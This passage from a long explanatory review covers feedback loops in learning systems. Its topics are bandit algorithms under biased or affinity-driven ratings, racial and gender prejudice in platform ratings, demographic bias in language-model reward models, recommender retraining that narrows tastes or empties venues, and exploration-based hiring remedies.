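Gaucher and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves the higher rate, apart from a small logarithmic factor, and prove that no algorithm can do better for some sets of options. The loss is larger when the groups have very different features, because few good comparisons between them are possible. Correcting the bias adds little to the loss when all the near-best options belong to one group, because a rough estimate of the penalty is enough to identify that group. The size of the penalty does not affect these bounds, since the algorithm must estimate large and small penalties equally precisely.

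The correction depends on a feature being worth the same in both groups. R's rating reveals the penalty only if a fifth of the course is worth the same to R as it would be to someone in P's group. If the groups differ in some real way that the features leave out, the model attributes that difference to prejudice. If raters undervalue a feature that is common in one group, such as a degree from a particular university, the model treats their lower ratings as accurate measures of merit.

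### Ratings that rise with a group's share

A penalty can also change as the system runs. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, study affinity bias, the tendency to favour people similar to oneself. Today's recruits sit on tomorrow's hiring committee, so a group that supplies more recruits will get better ratings later. In the model, which they call affinity bandits, each arm is a group of people with the same traits:

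average rating of a group = its true value × f(its share of past picks).

The function f never falls as the share rises, and the algorithm is not given f. Past picks include some made before the algorithm started, which represent the committee's initial make-up. True values never change.

In the simplest version, f is a group's share of past picks. Faw and colleagues tested this with two groups whose true values were 0.4 and 0.6. When each group has half of the past picks, the ratings are 0.2 and 0.3, so the better group is still rated higher. If the worse group has more than 60% of past picks, it gets the higher ratings, and each further pick increases its lead.

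Faw and colleagues ran UCB and two versions of EXP3, an algorithm designed for rewards that can change arbitrarily, for 20,000 rounds, with 60 runs for each starting point. The better group started with 10 earlier picks and the worse group with between 1 and 200. When the worse group had a large head start, all three algorithms were more likely than not to pick it in over half of the rounds. This sometimes happened even when the better group started well ahead. The algorithms use ratings as a measure of merit, so they keep picking a group with high early ratings, which raises its ratings further. Faw and colleagues also prove that UCB's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

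If the operator somehow knows f, dividing each rating by it corrects the average but also increases the noise. A group with 10 of the 110 past picks has a multiplier of 1/11, so the operator must multiply its ratings by 11, which multiplies the variance of the noise by 121. Inverse-probability weighting has the same weakness for districts that police rarely visit. Faw and colleagues gave corrected ratings to UCB-V, a version of UCB that accounts for variance, in 40 runs of 200,000 rounds each. UCB-V picked the worse group much more often than it did with unbiased ratings.

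A simpler method works better, even though it does not use f:

1. Pick every remaining group in turn, the same number of times.
2. Compare the average ratings from that round of picks.
3. Drop any group that is behind the leader by more than a set margin.
4. Repeat with more picks and half the margin.

When the groups take turns, their shares even out, and so do their multipliers. Suppose the worse group starts with 100 earlier picks and an average rating of 0.36, and the better group starts with 10 picks and an average of 0.05. After 170 more picks of each, both averages are 0.24. After 1,000 more of each, the worse group's average is 0.21 and the better group's is 0.29. The margin starts wide enough, and there are enough turns, that the system is unlikely to eliminate the better group because of the early ratings.

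Fairer comparisons take longer. With ten groups, each gets about a tenth of the picks, so if f equals the share, all ratings shrink to about a tenth of their true values. Telling the groups apart then takes on the order of 100 times as many picks as with unbiased ratings. Faw and colleagues prove that even an algorithm given the exact f still needs most of these extra picks. Their method must be given the number of rounds in advance, and its guarantee applies only when that number is large.

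Taking turns would not help with a fixed penalty. In the one-point example, B's ratings really are lower, so the method would eventually drop B. It works for affinity bias because equal shares make the bias equal for everyone. The method also drops whole groups, which may be acceptable if the groups are skill sets. Faw and colleagues acknowledge that assuming groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, differ in average merit is problematic.

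### The equal-merit assumption

In *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*, Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2020) assume the opposite, that both groups have the same average true reward. Any difference between the groups' average ratings must then be bias, which the algorithm can subtract. Their example is a lender that sees a down payment soon after granting a loan but learns only years later whether the borrower repays. If down payments understate how reliably one group repays, the algorithm raises that group's scores until the averages match. It still distinguishes stronger from weaker applicants within each group.

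Ratings alone cannot confirm the assumption. Suppose A's true and recorded success rates are both 0.60, while B's recorded rate is 0.55. At least three situations would produce these figures:

| B's true success rate | Penalty in the ratings | Error after raising B's score to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | None | 0.05 too high |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | None |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.05 too low |

More ratings would make the 0.55 figure more precise but would not show which row is true. To find out, an operator needs an outcome that the raters do not influence, such as loan repayment. The operator may still decide to treat the groups as equally good, for example because past discrimination could explain the measured differences. That is a decision about how to treat people, and the algorithm's success at equalising scores is not evidence for it.

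Schumann and colleagues first tested their algorithm on simulated data with a known bias. It ended up picking the penalised group in proportion to its size, and its true regret was about as low as a standard algorithm's regret when measured by the biased rewards. They then used data on household income in the Philippines, where households headed by women often earn more than those headed by men. They treated the lower incomes of male-headed households as bias, and the algorithm came to pick these households almost half the time. But the data were recorded incomes, not opinions, so the algorithm may have removed a real difference. Schumann and colleagues present this test only as an illustration and note that they could not calculate true regret on real data.

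### Prejudice in customer ratings

The best recent evidence that live ratings contain prejudice comes from a home-repair platform in the United States and Canada. *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, 2025) analysed 69,971 ratings from before and after the company replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* (Franklin) reports that on the old scale, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour* reports that 86.9% of white workers' ratings were top marks, compared with 83.4% for non-white workers. Because average ratings determined each worker's cut of the revenue from later jobs, non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned for the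 same work.

After the switch, the racial gaps in ratings and income disappeared. The company had not announced the switch, so a sudden change in work quality is an unlikely explanation.

Botelho and colleagues' experiments make prejudice a more likely explanation than the alternative, that a two-point scale hides small differences of every kind, including real ones. Participants rated identical work by white or non-white workers, and the racial gap in ratings was larger on the five-star scale. The two-point scale made the most difference among participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality. The researchers note in their summary, *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, that the study covered only male workers and needs replication.

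This platform used ratings to set pay, but a bandit algorithm could have used them to choose workers. If the two groups were its arms and a top mark counted as success, the Lai-Robbins formula implies that non-white workers would receive only about 2,750 picks in a million. Even a two-point scale may not prevent this. Franklin gives positive ratings under the new two-point system of 95.9% for white workers and 95.4% for non-white workers, a difference that may be due to chance. If it were real and permanent, non-white workers would still receive only about 45,000 picks in a million by the same formula. Because the algorithm is designed to favor the arm with the higher average, a difference too small to matter in a pay formula can decide almost every pick.

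Ratings can also reduce discrimination. Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, studied 224,749 drivers on BlaBlaCar, a French platform for sharing long car journeys, where passengers see a driver's name, photograph and reviews before booking. They compared the revenue of drivers with Arabic or African backgrounds with that of otherwise similar drivers:

| Reviews so far | Revenue gap for minority drivers |
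|---|---|
| 0–5 | 11.6% |
| 6–15 | 8.2% |
| More than 15 | 3.3% |

A railway strike in 2018 helped show that reviews caused at least part of this change. Drivers who happened to travel on strike days filled more seats and so collected reviews faster. Among drivers with 15 reviews or fewer, this later raised revenue per trip by €2.86 for minority drivers and €1.78 for others, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

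On BlaBlaCar, most of the prejudice seems to affect bookings rather than ratings. Lambin and Palikot estimate that passengers expected rides with new minority drivers to merit 3.06 out of 5, but passengers rated those rides 4.92 on average. When people rate fairly after a ride they were reluctant to book, more ratings correct these low expectations. However, minority drivers set lower introductory prices and made more effort to earn their first reviews.

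A small rating gap of about 0.1 grades remained among experienced BlaBlaCar drivers, and Lambin and Palikot model it as a true difference in quality. Botelho and colleagues attributed a gap of 0.07 stars to prejudice, but they had support from experiments with identical work, while the BlaBlaCar figure rests on passengers' ratings alone. Lambin and Palikot's assumption affects their main result, an estimate that accurate expectations would remove about half of new minority drivers' disadvantage in expected profit. They attribute the rest to the difference in quality, but if the remaining rating gap is itself due to prejudice, more than half of the disadvantage is unjustified.

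*Unmasking Hiring Bias* (2025) found that women on a freelance platform were 51.2% more likely than men to receive less than five stars. This relative difference is much larger than the one on the home-repair platform, but here too, we can't tell how much of it is unfair without an independent measure of the work.

A platform may therefore have to act without knowing the size of the bias. Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, simulated a platform on which customers sometimes rate good work by a marginalised group as bad. Promoting highly rated providers gave customers better service but reduced demand for that group. Reserving some search results for the group's highly rated members removed much of the unfairness with little loss of service quality, and still helped when the platform had only a rough estimate of the bias. Because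 the simulation assumes the bias exists, it cannot show whether a given platform needs the remedy.

### Ratings used to train language models

Developers of language models also use human ratings as rewards. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A prejudice shared by the raters can become part of the reward for millions of answers that no person has rated. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which examines how reward models treat African American Language, notes that most data sets have little public information about who rates the answers. This makes it hard to check whether the raters are representative.

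*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a test that adds a phrase such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the same answer and checks whether the reward model's preference changes. Because the rest of the answer is identical, the test doesn't have to assume equal merit, as a comparison of home repairs would. Opinions on controversial topics have no such common standard, so Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with the views of different demographic groups. The models matched several groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes, and prompting them to reflect a particular group's preferences did not solve the problem.

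*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) separates two kinds of bias that affect training differently. The researchers gave a reward model the same answer to two versions of a prompt that differed only in the race or gender mentioned. Scores were about 0.24 higher, on the reward model's own scale, when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. This constant preference does not affect GRPO, a common training method, because GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and the constant cancels out. For the same reason, Gaucher and colleagues' fixed penalty does not change the ranking within a group.

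The reward model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the race or gender in the prompt. This bonus differs between answers to the same prompt, so it does not cancel when GRPO subtracts their average score. GRPO therefore trains the language model to answer people differently according to their race or gender. Subtracting each demographic group's average score, as Schumann and colleagues do, would not remove that incentive.

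## Recommenders that change behaviour and then retrain on it

The models of policing and of prejudiced ratings assume that crime rates and workers' skills stay the same, however often the system picks a district or worker. A recommender, however, can change the behaviour it learns from, because what people choose depends on what they see. If a music service shows Finnish listeners mostly American songs, they will play more American songs. Engineers then retrain the model on those plays, and it ranks American songs even higher.

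The listeners' taste may have changed, or they may like Finnish music as much as ever but see less of it. The logs look the same either way, and the model treats both as preference. This can widen gaps between groups because the largest group supplies most of the data and its habits shape what everyone else sees. Researchers have studied both possibilities mainly through simulation.

### Taste drift

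Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled a single user whose interest in each item is a number, μ. Positive numbers stand for liking and negative ones for dislike. Each round has three steps:

1. The system shows the user five items.
2. The user clicks on each one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% for an interest of 0 and 73% for an interest of 1.
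3. The user's interest in each displayed item moves by a small step, in one direction after a click and in the other if there was no click.

When the step δ is positive, a click raises interest by δ and an ignored showing lowers it by δ. If p is the chance of a click, interest changes by δ × (2p − 1) per showing on average. It therefore tends to rise when the user clicks more than half the time and fall when they click less than half the time.

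Small differences between groups can grow in this way. Suppose members of one group initially click on an item 55% of the time and members of another 45%, and the step is 0.01. After 500 showings to everyone, the typical member of the first group clicks 89% of the time and the typical member of the second 11%. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 78, although both groups saw the item equally often.

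Jiang and colleagues measure drift by the distance between a user's current interests and the original ones:

distance = √(sum over all items of (current interest − original interest)²)

They call interests weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds any limit, even if it shrinks again afterwards, and strongly degenerate if it eventually stays above any limit. For an item that the system never stops showing, weak degeneracy requires only that interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising, and interest below it a chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest is bounded and that the average push outwards does not fade away at the extremes.

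Infinite interest is a mathematical idealisation. The chance of a click already exceeds 99% at an interest of 5, so the practical question is how quickly people's interest reaches that level.

The conditions also leave out boredom. In a simpler version of the model, the next value of interest is (1 + k) × current interest + b. If k is positive, interest usually grows exponentially. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.05, for example, it settles at 0.5 however often the item appears, as might happen with a song that people tire of. Whether interest grows without limit therefore depends on how people react to repetition, while the recommender affects the speed. Jiang and colleagues note that interests are hidden, so testing this on real users requires a good proxy for them.

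### What speeds drift up and what slows it down

Jiang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing from 100 items over 5,000 rounds. The table lists them from fastest drift to slowest. The last column comes from a second experiment of 10,000 rounds, in which new items kept arriving.

| Algorithm | How it chooses | Did a growing pool stop the drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Picks the items with the largest steps | No |
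| Oracle | Picks the items the user likes most at the moment, without error | No |
| Thompson sampling | Learns from clicks | Only with fast growth |
| UCB | Learns from clicks, and tries every new item first | Almost, even with slow growth |
| Random | Picks at random | Yes, even with slow growth |

All the algorithms except the random one soon narrowed their choices to about five items. Accurate predictions speed up drift because people click on what they already like, and each click makes them like it more. The Optimal Oracle causes the fastest drift and also collects the most clicks in the long run, so a company that planned for long-run clicks would have a reason to move towards faster drift.

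A larger pool slows the two bandit algorithms because they spend more rounds exploring. With 10,000 items and five places per round, UCB needs 2,000 rounds to show every item once. But this only postpones the problem, because with a pool of fixed size the system must show at least one item an unlimited number of times, and the user's interest in that item can keep drifting. If the pool grows at least in proportion to time, the system can cap the number of times it shows any one item.

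In the second experiment, the pool grew either slowly, from 100 items to 600 over 10,000 rounds, or fast, by five items every round (about 50,000 in total). The two oracles drifted anyway, because nothing required them to recommend the new items. Counting new items may also overstate how much a growing catalogue helps, because Jiang and colleagues let an "item" stand for a whole category, and a hundred new videos on one topic could all feed the same interest.

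Random errors slow drift less reliably than new items do. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the Oracle's scores, drift sped up, because the Oracle then selected items with larger steps that it would otherwise have passed over. Drift slowed only when they added more noise.

The loop can also persist when users' changing moods make their choices inconsistent. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) modelled this inconsistency by adding random noise to the user's interests. They prove that interest still grows without limit if the noise is bounded and averages zero, and the same items stay at the top. This happens because good and bad moods cancel out, and clicks on a favourite item remain more likely than not. In simulations with Thompson sampling, interest kept growing, though more slowly, even when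 the noise was ten times as large as the strongest initial interest.

Forgetting does limit the loop. Khritankov and Pilkevich let users occasionally lose interest in an item, for example because they have had enough of it or something else has caught their attention. Their result implies that the average rise in interest stays below

δ × (1/((1 − s) × q) − 1),

where δ is now the average step, q is the chance of a reset in each round, and s is the share of the accumulated interest that survives a reset. Their average step was 0.005. With complete resets once in 100 rounds, interest can rise by about 0.5 on average. For an item that starts at 0, that corresponds to a click rate of 62%. With resets once in 1,000 rounds, the limit is about 5, or a click rate of 99%. So the frequency of resets decides whether drift is mild or extreme, and Khritankov and Pilkevich leave it to future research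 to estimate that frequency from real behaviour.

### Retraining when tastes stay the same

A recommender can also change users' behaviour without changing their tastes. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose enjoyment of each item was fixed. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user then chose one item they had not chosen before. Their choices depended on a fairly good idea of what they would enjoy and on how high each item was in the list.

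Four of the algorithms were realistic. They ranked items by overall popularity, by how well the items' attributes matched the user's, by the choices of the user's friends, or by matrix factorisation, which uses patterns across all users' choices. Two others were included for comparison, a random one and an "ideal" one that ranked items by the user's true enjoyment.

Chaney and colleagues ran each algorithm two ways. In one, they collected data for 50 rounds, trained the model once and observed 50 more rounds. In the other, they collected data for 10 rounds, then retrained the model in each of the remaining 90.

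To measure how alike people's behaviour had become, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the model. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users with 50 items each, 20 of them shared, would score 20/80, or 0.25. Since people with similar tastes should make similar choices, the researchers subtracted the same pairs' score under ideal recommendations.

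After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal algorithm and then returned to its level. With constant retraining, similarity kept rising above that level, without a corresponding gain in enjoyment. Users who enjoyed their items least tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their partner's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose most, because a model that summarises everyone with a few numbers describes them poorly. The simulation supports this only indirectly, because it did not assign users to social groups.

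Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from the published description and ran it 400 times for each algorithm and training schedule. They too found far more convergence with repeated training, but some of the difference may be due to other ways in which the schedules differed. The model trained once had five times as much initial data, and it never recommended items that arrived after its training, although users still came across new items by chance.

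### Popular items and minority users

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, show with simple arithmetic how retraining can compound it. Suppose a data set contains 1,000 choices, and the chosen films have 500 viewers each on average. The recommender favours films with 600 viewers, and users add 100 of these to the data. The average rises to

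(1,000 × 500 + 100 × 600)/1,100 = 509.

If the next model again recommends films more popular than the average in its data, the average rises again. The direction depends on the algorithm, since a recommender that favoured less popular films would lower the average.

Mansoury and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of recommendation and retraining on MovieLens, a data set of about a million film ratings. Their minority group was women, who made up 1,709 of the 6,040 users (28%) and supplied 25% of the ratings. In each round, users picked films from their recommendations, favouring those near the top of the list, and the simulation added these films to their histories.

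Mansoury and colleagues described each user's taste as the share of each genre in that user's history, and measured change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Under all three algorithms tested, women's histories moved further from their starting point than men's. The researchers call the difference significant, but they show its size only in a chart. Women's histories also moved towards the original average of all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings, while men's histories moved slightly away from it.

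The difference between men's and women's histories shrank sharply as a result. An operator who tracked only that difference would see it shrink, even though women were receiving films increasingly unlike the ones they had first chosen. To notice the problem, the operator would have to compare each group with its own past. Mansoury and colleagues point out that only the record of people's taste changed in their simulation. The women's actual preferences may have stayed the same. If so, the later models were learning from a less accurate record of them.

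Retraining can also reduce how much local music a recommender suggests. *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 rounds of retraining with nearly 12,000 listeners from the music site Last.fm. At the start, 18% of the average listener's music came from artists in their own country. Under NeuMF, a neural network, the share of local music in the recommendations ended up 40% lower, at about 11%, and the share of American music ended up 17% higher. Under LightGCN, another neural network, neither share changed significantly.

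Every model except LightGCN already recommended a different share of local music in the first round, before its own choices had entered the data, so the loop did not cause all of the difference. Further retraining widened the difference under NeuMF and one other model, which is amplification by the strict definition. Under ItemKNN and BPR, however, the share seemed to be returning to its original level.

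ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, kept the overall share of local music almost constant, but it changed individual listeners' mix of local, American and other music more than any other personalised model. Some people received more local music than before and others less, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average. Most models distorted the mix most for listeners in Finland, Poland, Russia, Japan and Italy. Having little local music in the data does not fully explain this, because Norway and the Netherlands also had little and their listeners' mix was distorted less. Earlier research suggests that Norwegian and Dutch listeners play a lot of American music anyway.

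### Restaurants in four American cities

Restaurants, unlike songs, have limited capacity, and a recommendation to one diner changes whom the others meet. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026) included both features in a simulation built from the GPS records of people in the Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago areas. They followed 8,000 residents in the Chicago area and 4,000 in each of the others, with equal numbers from neighbourhoods in each quarter of the income distribution.

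The simulation kept the dates and durations of all residents' recorded trips and changed only where they went to eat. On each of these trips, the recommender suggested up to 20 venues within a realistic distance. No venue could receive more than 1.5 times its recorded visits for that week. In the main version, residents always chose one of the suggested venues, picking higher-scoring ones more often. The researchers retrained the model at the end of each week on the previous four months of trips, for about three simulated years. For comparison, they repeated the simulation with models trained only once, on the original visits.

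They measured two outcomes. One was the share of venues that received no visits from the simulated residents in three months. The other was income segregation, based on how a person's time in venues divides among people from the four income groups:

segregation = 2/3 × (the sum over the four groups of the difference between that group's share and 1/4)

The differences are absolute values, so someone whose company is 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% from the four groups scores 2/3 × (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15), or 0.27. An even mix scores 0, and meeting only one group scores 1. Company also includes the thousands of other people in the GPS data who kept their real visits.

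The results for Boston were:

| Algorithm | Basis of its ranking | Accuracy | Segregation, trained once | Segregation, retrained | Venues without visits, trained once | Venues without visits, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The resident's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.307 | 0.353 | 15% | 46% |
| ItemKNN | Venues that share visitors | 0.308 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 5% | 21% |
| UserKNN | Visits of similar residents | 0.271 | 0.250 | 0.225 | 19% | 62% |
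| Markov | Where people usually go next | 0.066 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 12% | 47% |

(Accuracy is higher when the venue that a person really visited appears near the top of the list. Segregation in the real visits was 0.291.)

Across the four areas, between 21% and 71% of venues lost every simulated visit with weekly retraining, compared with 5% to 30% without it. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the loss, depending on the area and the algorithm. The cause is selective feedback. A venue that goes four months without a visit drops out of the training data, and the recommender stops suggesting it. Choosing at random among the venues within reach left only 3% of Boston's venues unvisited, so distance and capacity limits account for little of the loss.

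These venues did not necessarily close. The measure covers a sample of residents, and other people in the data still visited many of them.

The effect of retraining on segregation depended on the algorithm. UR-POI, the most accurate algorithm in every area, left people 15% to 21% more segregated than their real visits did, and retraining caused about three quarters of that increase. UR-POI works rather like the urn model of policing, with one urn for each resident. Each visit to a place makes another more likely, so people keep returning to the same places and the same company. UserKNN and Markov rely more on other people's visits and reduced segregation by sending residents from different neighbourhoods to the same places. Retraining reduced it further. But they also concentrated visits on fewer venues, and UserKNN left the most venues empty in all four areas.

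Residents of the poorest neighbourhoods were the most segregated to begin with, and UR-POI raised their segregation score in Boston from 0.360 to 0.413. The score of the richest quarter rose even more, from 0.256 to 0.322, so the gap between the two groups narrowed slightly, as it did in the other three areas. The harm here is that everyone became more segregated, which a measure of the gap between income groups would not show.

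Among venues, the loss did follow existing inequalities and was greatest in neighbourhoods with few visits at the start. Lower-income neighbourhoods also lost more venues, but income mattered much less than how busy a neighbourhood was. An increase of one standard deviation in activity cut the odds that a venue went unvisited by 48%. The same increase in household income cut them by 8%, after allowing for activity and other characteristics.

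### Giving less popular venues a bonus

Weng and colleagues then tested a remedy that leaves the recommendation algorithm in place and changes the order of its results:

new score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × bonus

The bonus is 1/log(2 + n), where n is the number of residents who visited the venue in the past four months. Like the UCB bonus, it shrinks as data accumulate. Both parts are first rescaled to between 0 and 1. A larger λ boosts less popular venues more but makes the list less accurate at predicting where people would have gone. For each algorithm in Boston, the researchers chose the strongest version they had tested that reduced accuracy by no more than 15%.

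| Algorithm | Accuracy lost | Change in unvisited venues | Change in segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 11.3% | −58.3% | −7.0% |
| ItemKNN | 13.7% | −54.3% | −14.2% |
| UserKNN | 13.5% | −75.4% | −3.6% |
| Markov | 14.5% | −73.4% | +1.1% |

With UR-POI's bonus, the share of unvisited venues would fall from 46% to about 19%, and segregation would fall from 21% to 13% above its level without a recommender.

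Mixing can have a social downside if it sends people to places where they feel out of place. Weng and colleagues measured the share of each person's venues where the person's own income group made up at least half of the other visitors, weighted by time. This share fell by 8% under ItemKNN and rose under the other three algorithms.

A remedy that matched each person's list to their own past share of less popular venues had little effect. It changed the number of unvisited venues by between −9% and +1%, depending on its settings. Most people had rarely visited less popular venues, so a list that matched their history included few of them.

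Changing the algorithm can reduce accuracy less than adding the bonus does. Switching from UR-POI to ItemKNN lowers accuracy by only 4% to 5% and reduces both harms in every area. But a company that chose by accuracy on past visits would reject both changes, because that test measures the lost accuracy and none of the later benefits.

### What the simulations assume about people

Simulated users follow rules a programmer wrote, so what looks like a finding can be an assumption built into the simulation. In Jiang and colleagues' model, tastes drift because clicks reinforce them. In the film and music studies, users add to their histories only from the recommendation list. Lesota and colleagues' simulated listeners are about two and a half times as likely to choose the first song as the tenth, regardless of which countries the songs come from. Simulated Finns therefore never skip an American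 song to hear a Finnish one, though real listeners might.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) shows how a rule of this kind can drive a result. The researchers simulated two years of monthly retraining using Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, and varied how often users followed recommendations. Each person's consumption became less varied over time at every level, which they attribute to the feedback loop. But this happened even when users never followed recommendations. The decline in that case must come from the rule for independent choices, which draws 40% of a user's options from things that user has bought or played before and another 40% from whatever is popular.

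Comparing the levels with each other shows more clearly what the recommender adds. When users followed recommendations more often, individual Last.fm listeners spread their listening more evenly over the artists they played, while Amazon purchases as a whole became more concentrated. Under one algorithm, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 with full reliance on them, where 0 means all items sell equally and a value close to 1 means a few account for nearly all sales. This pattern may not carry over to real platforms, since Weng and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on Spotify that found the reverse, with less variety for each person and more overall.

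The choice of measure can matter as much as the rules for users. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), from the same research group as Lucherini and colleagues, changed one line in their copy of Chaney and colleagues' simulation so that it paired users by their true tastes, which never change, instead of by the model's latest estimate of those tastes. Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, but with the new one, matrix factorisation and attribute matching made people's choices less alike than ideal recommendations did, the opposite of the original finding.

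Winecoff and colleagues also explain that the studies are hard to combine because they measure different things. Chaney and colleagues measure how similar people become to one another, while Jiang and colleagues measure how far one person's interests move. A recommender could make each person's choices more varied and still make everyone's choices more alike.

Comparing a retrained model with one trained once partly answers the objection. In the city study, both versions use the same residents, trips, capacity limits and rule for following recommendations. Under UR-POI, 15% of Boston's venues go unvisited when the model is trained once and 46% when it is retrained on its own results, so the increase comes from retraining. Neither Mansoury and colleagues nor Lesota and colleagues made this comparison, so it is unclear how far a model trained once would also have changed women's film histories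 or reduced the share of local music.

The assumptions can still affect the size of the difference. In the main version, residents always follow the recommendations, so after four months the training data contain only restaurant visits that the algorithm suggested. When Weng and colleagues let residents ignore some of the recommendations, fewer venues lost all their visits. The algorithms kept the same order from most to least segregating, even when residents followed only a quarter of the recommendations. The ranking of the algorithms is therefore better supported than any particular percentage. The comparison with models trained once pools all residents, so it does not show whether retraining widened or narrowed the differences between income groups.

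Taste drift is harder to isolate because a frozen model, trained only once, still makes recommendations that can change people's interests. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, even random recommendations slowly changed interests. If the retrained and frozen models shift tastes by the same amount, comparing them will not reveal the shift. Detecting it would require a third group of users who receive no recommendations, and a measure of interest that does not rely on clicks.

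## Learning that narrows gaps: the case for exploration, and who bears its cost

In the three accounts so far, a feedback loop creates, preserves or widens a gap. With exploration, a loop can also narrow a gap that comes from a lack of data, even without a diversity target. Most research on this idea concerns hiring.

### How unprejudiced firms can stop hiring a minority

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, modelled a market in which N firms hire one worker each, one firm after another. Each firm sees the candidates' characteristics, such as exam scores and references, but not their skill:

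skill = characteristics × weights for the candidate's group + an unpredictable part.

Firms don't know the weights at first, so each firm estimates them from the shared records of past hires and then hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill, which is the greedy rule. Firms estimate the weights separately for each group because the same document can mean different things for different groups. For example, referees write differently about women and men. In the model, though, the two groups are identical and no firm is prejudiced, so any lasting difference in hiring comes from the learning process.

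If the first few minority workers happen to do badly, firms predict low skill for the whole group, hire from the majority and collect no data that could correct the mistake. Komiyama and Noda use the term "perpetual underestimation" for cases where firms never hire from the group again.

Whether the low prediction for minority candidates lasts depends on how many majority candidates compete for each job. With one candidate from each group, the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that the firm hires the minority candidate despite the prediction. These hires supply the missing data, and regret grows only as √N, up to logarithmic factors.

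If ten majority candidates apply for every job instead, each has an even chance of being above the group's average. All ten fall below it, giving the minority candidate an opening, about once in 1,024 (2¹⁰) jobs. Komiyama and Noda prove that with one minority candidate, one characteristic and more than log₂ N majority candidates per job, where N is the number of jobs, the risk of perpetual underestimation hardly falls as N grows, and average regret rises almost in proportion to N. Ten majority candidates are enough to pass that threshold for 1,000 jobs, and 20 are enough for a million.

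### A temporary subsidy or an interview rule

A firm that hires a minority worker as an experiment bears the cost, while later firms share the information. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a subsidy based on the upper confidence bound rule. The government pays the firm the difference between the hired candidate's predicted skill and the highest skill that is still plausible given the data. Suppose a minority candidate has a predicted skill of 5 and an upper bound of 7, while a well-understood majority candidate has a predicted skill of 6 and an upper bound of 6.1. With subsidies of 2 and 0.1, the firm does better by hiring the minority candidate.

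This subsidy ends perpetual underestimation, but the payments never stop entirely, and their total grows roughly as √N. Under a second version, payments stop once the remaining uncertainty is small compared with the ordinary variation among candidates. From then on, strong minority candidates and weak majority ones appear together often enough for firms to keep learning without the subsidy. Regret still grows as √N, but a hundred times as many hires would raise the total subsidy only slightly, compared with about tenfold under the first version.

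The Rooney Rule, which began in American football, requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate for each job. It needs no subsidy. In Komiyama and Noda's version, a firm interviews two finalists and learns something new about each, so a minority finalist can get the job even if the firm's initial prediction for them was low. The rule works well only if interviews are informative.

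The rule disadvantages skilled majority candidates. When the majority is much larger, its second-best candidate is often stronger than the best minority candidate, but doesn't get an interview under the rule. This recurs with every job, even after firms have learned to judge both groups accurately. In a simulation of 1,000 hires, dropping the rule after the first 100 gave lower regret and fairer hiring.

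The argument for temporary measures depends on the groups being equally skilled. Komiyama and Noda note that if skill differs between groups, fairness and efficiency will often conflict, and firms that learn accurately may still hire unequally.

### One company's hiring records

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested the idea on data from a US Fortune 500 company. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Its recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and only one in ten interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of those hired.

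Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017 and then let each choose whom to interview from later ones. The first ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The second, a version of UCB, added a bonus:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty bonus.

The bonus was larger for applicants whose education, work history or demographic traits were unusual in the data. Both algorithms retrained after every 100 applicants and selected as many people each month as the recruiters had.

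| | Recruiters | Ordinary prediction | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
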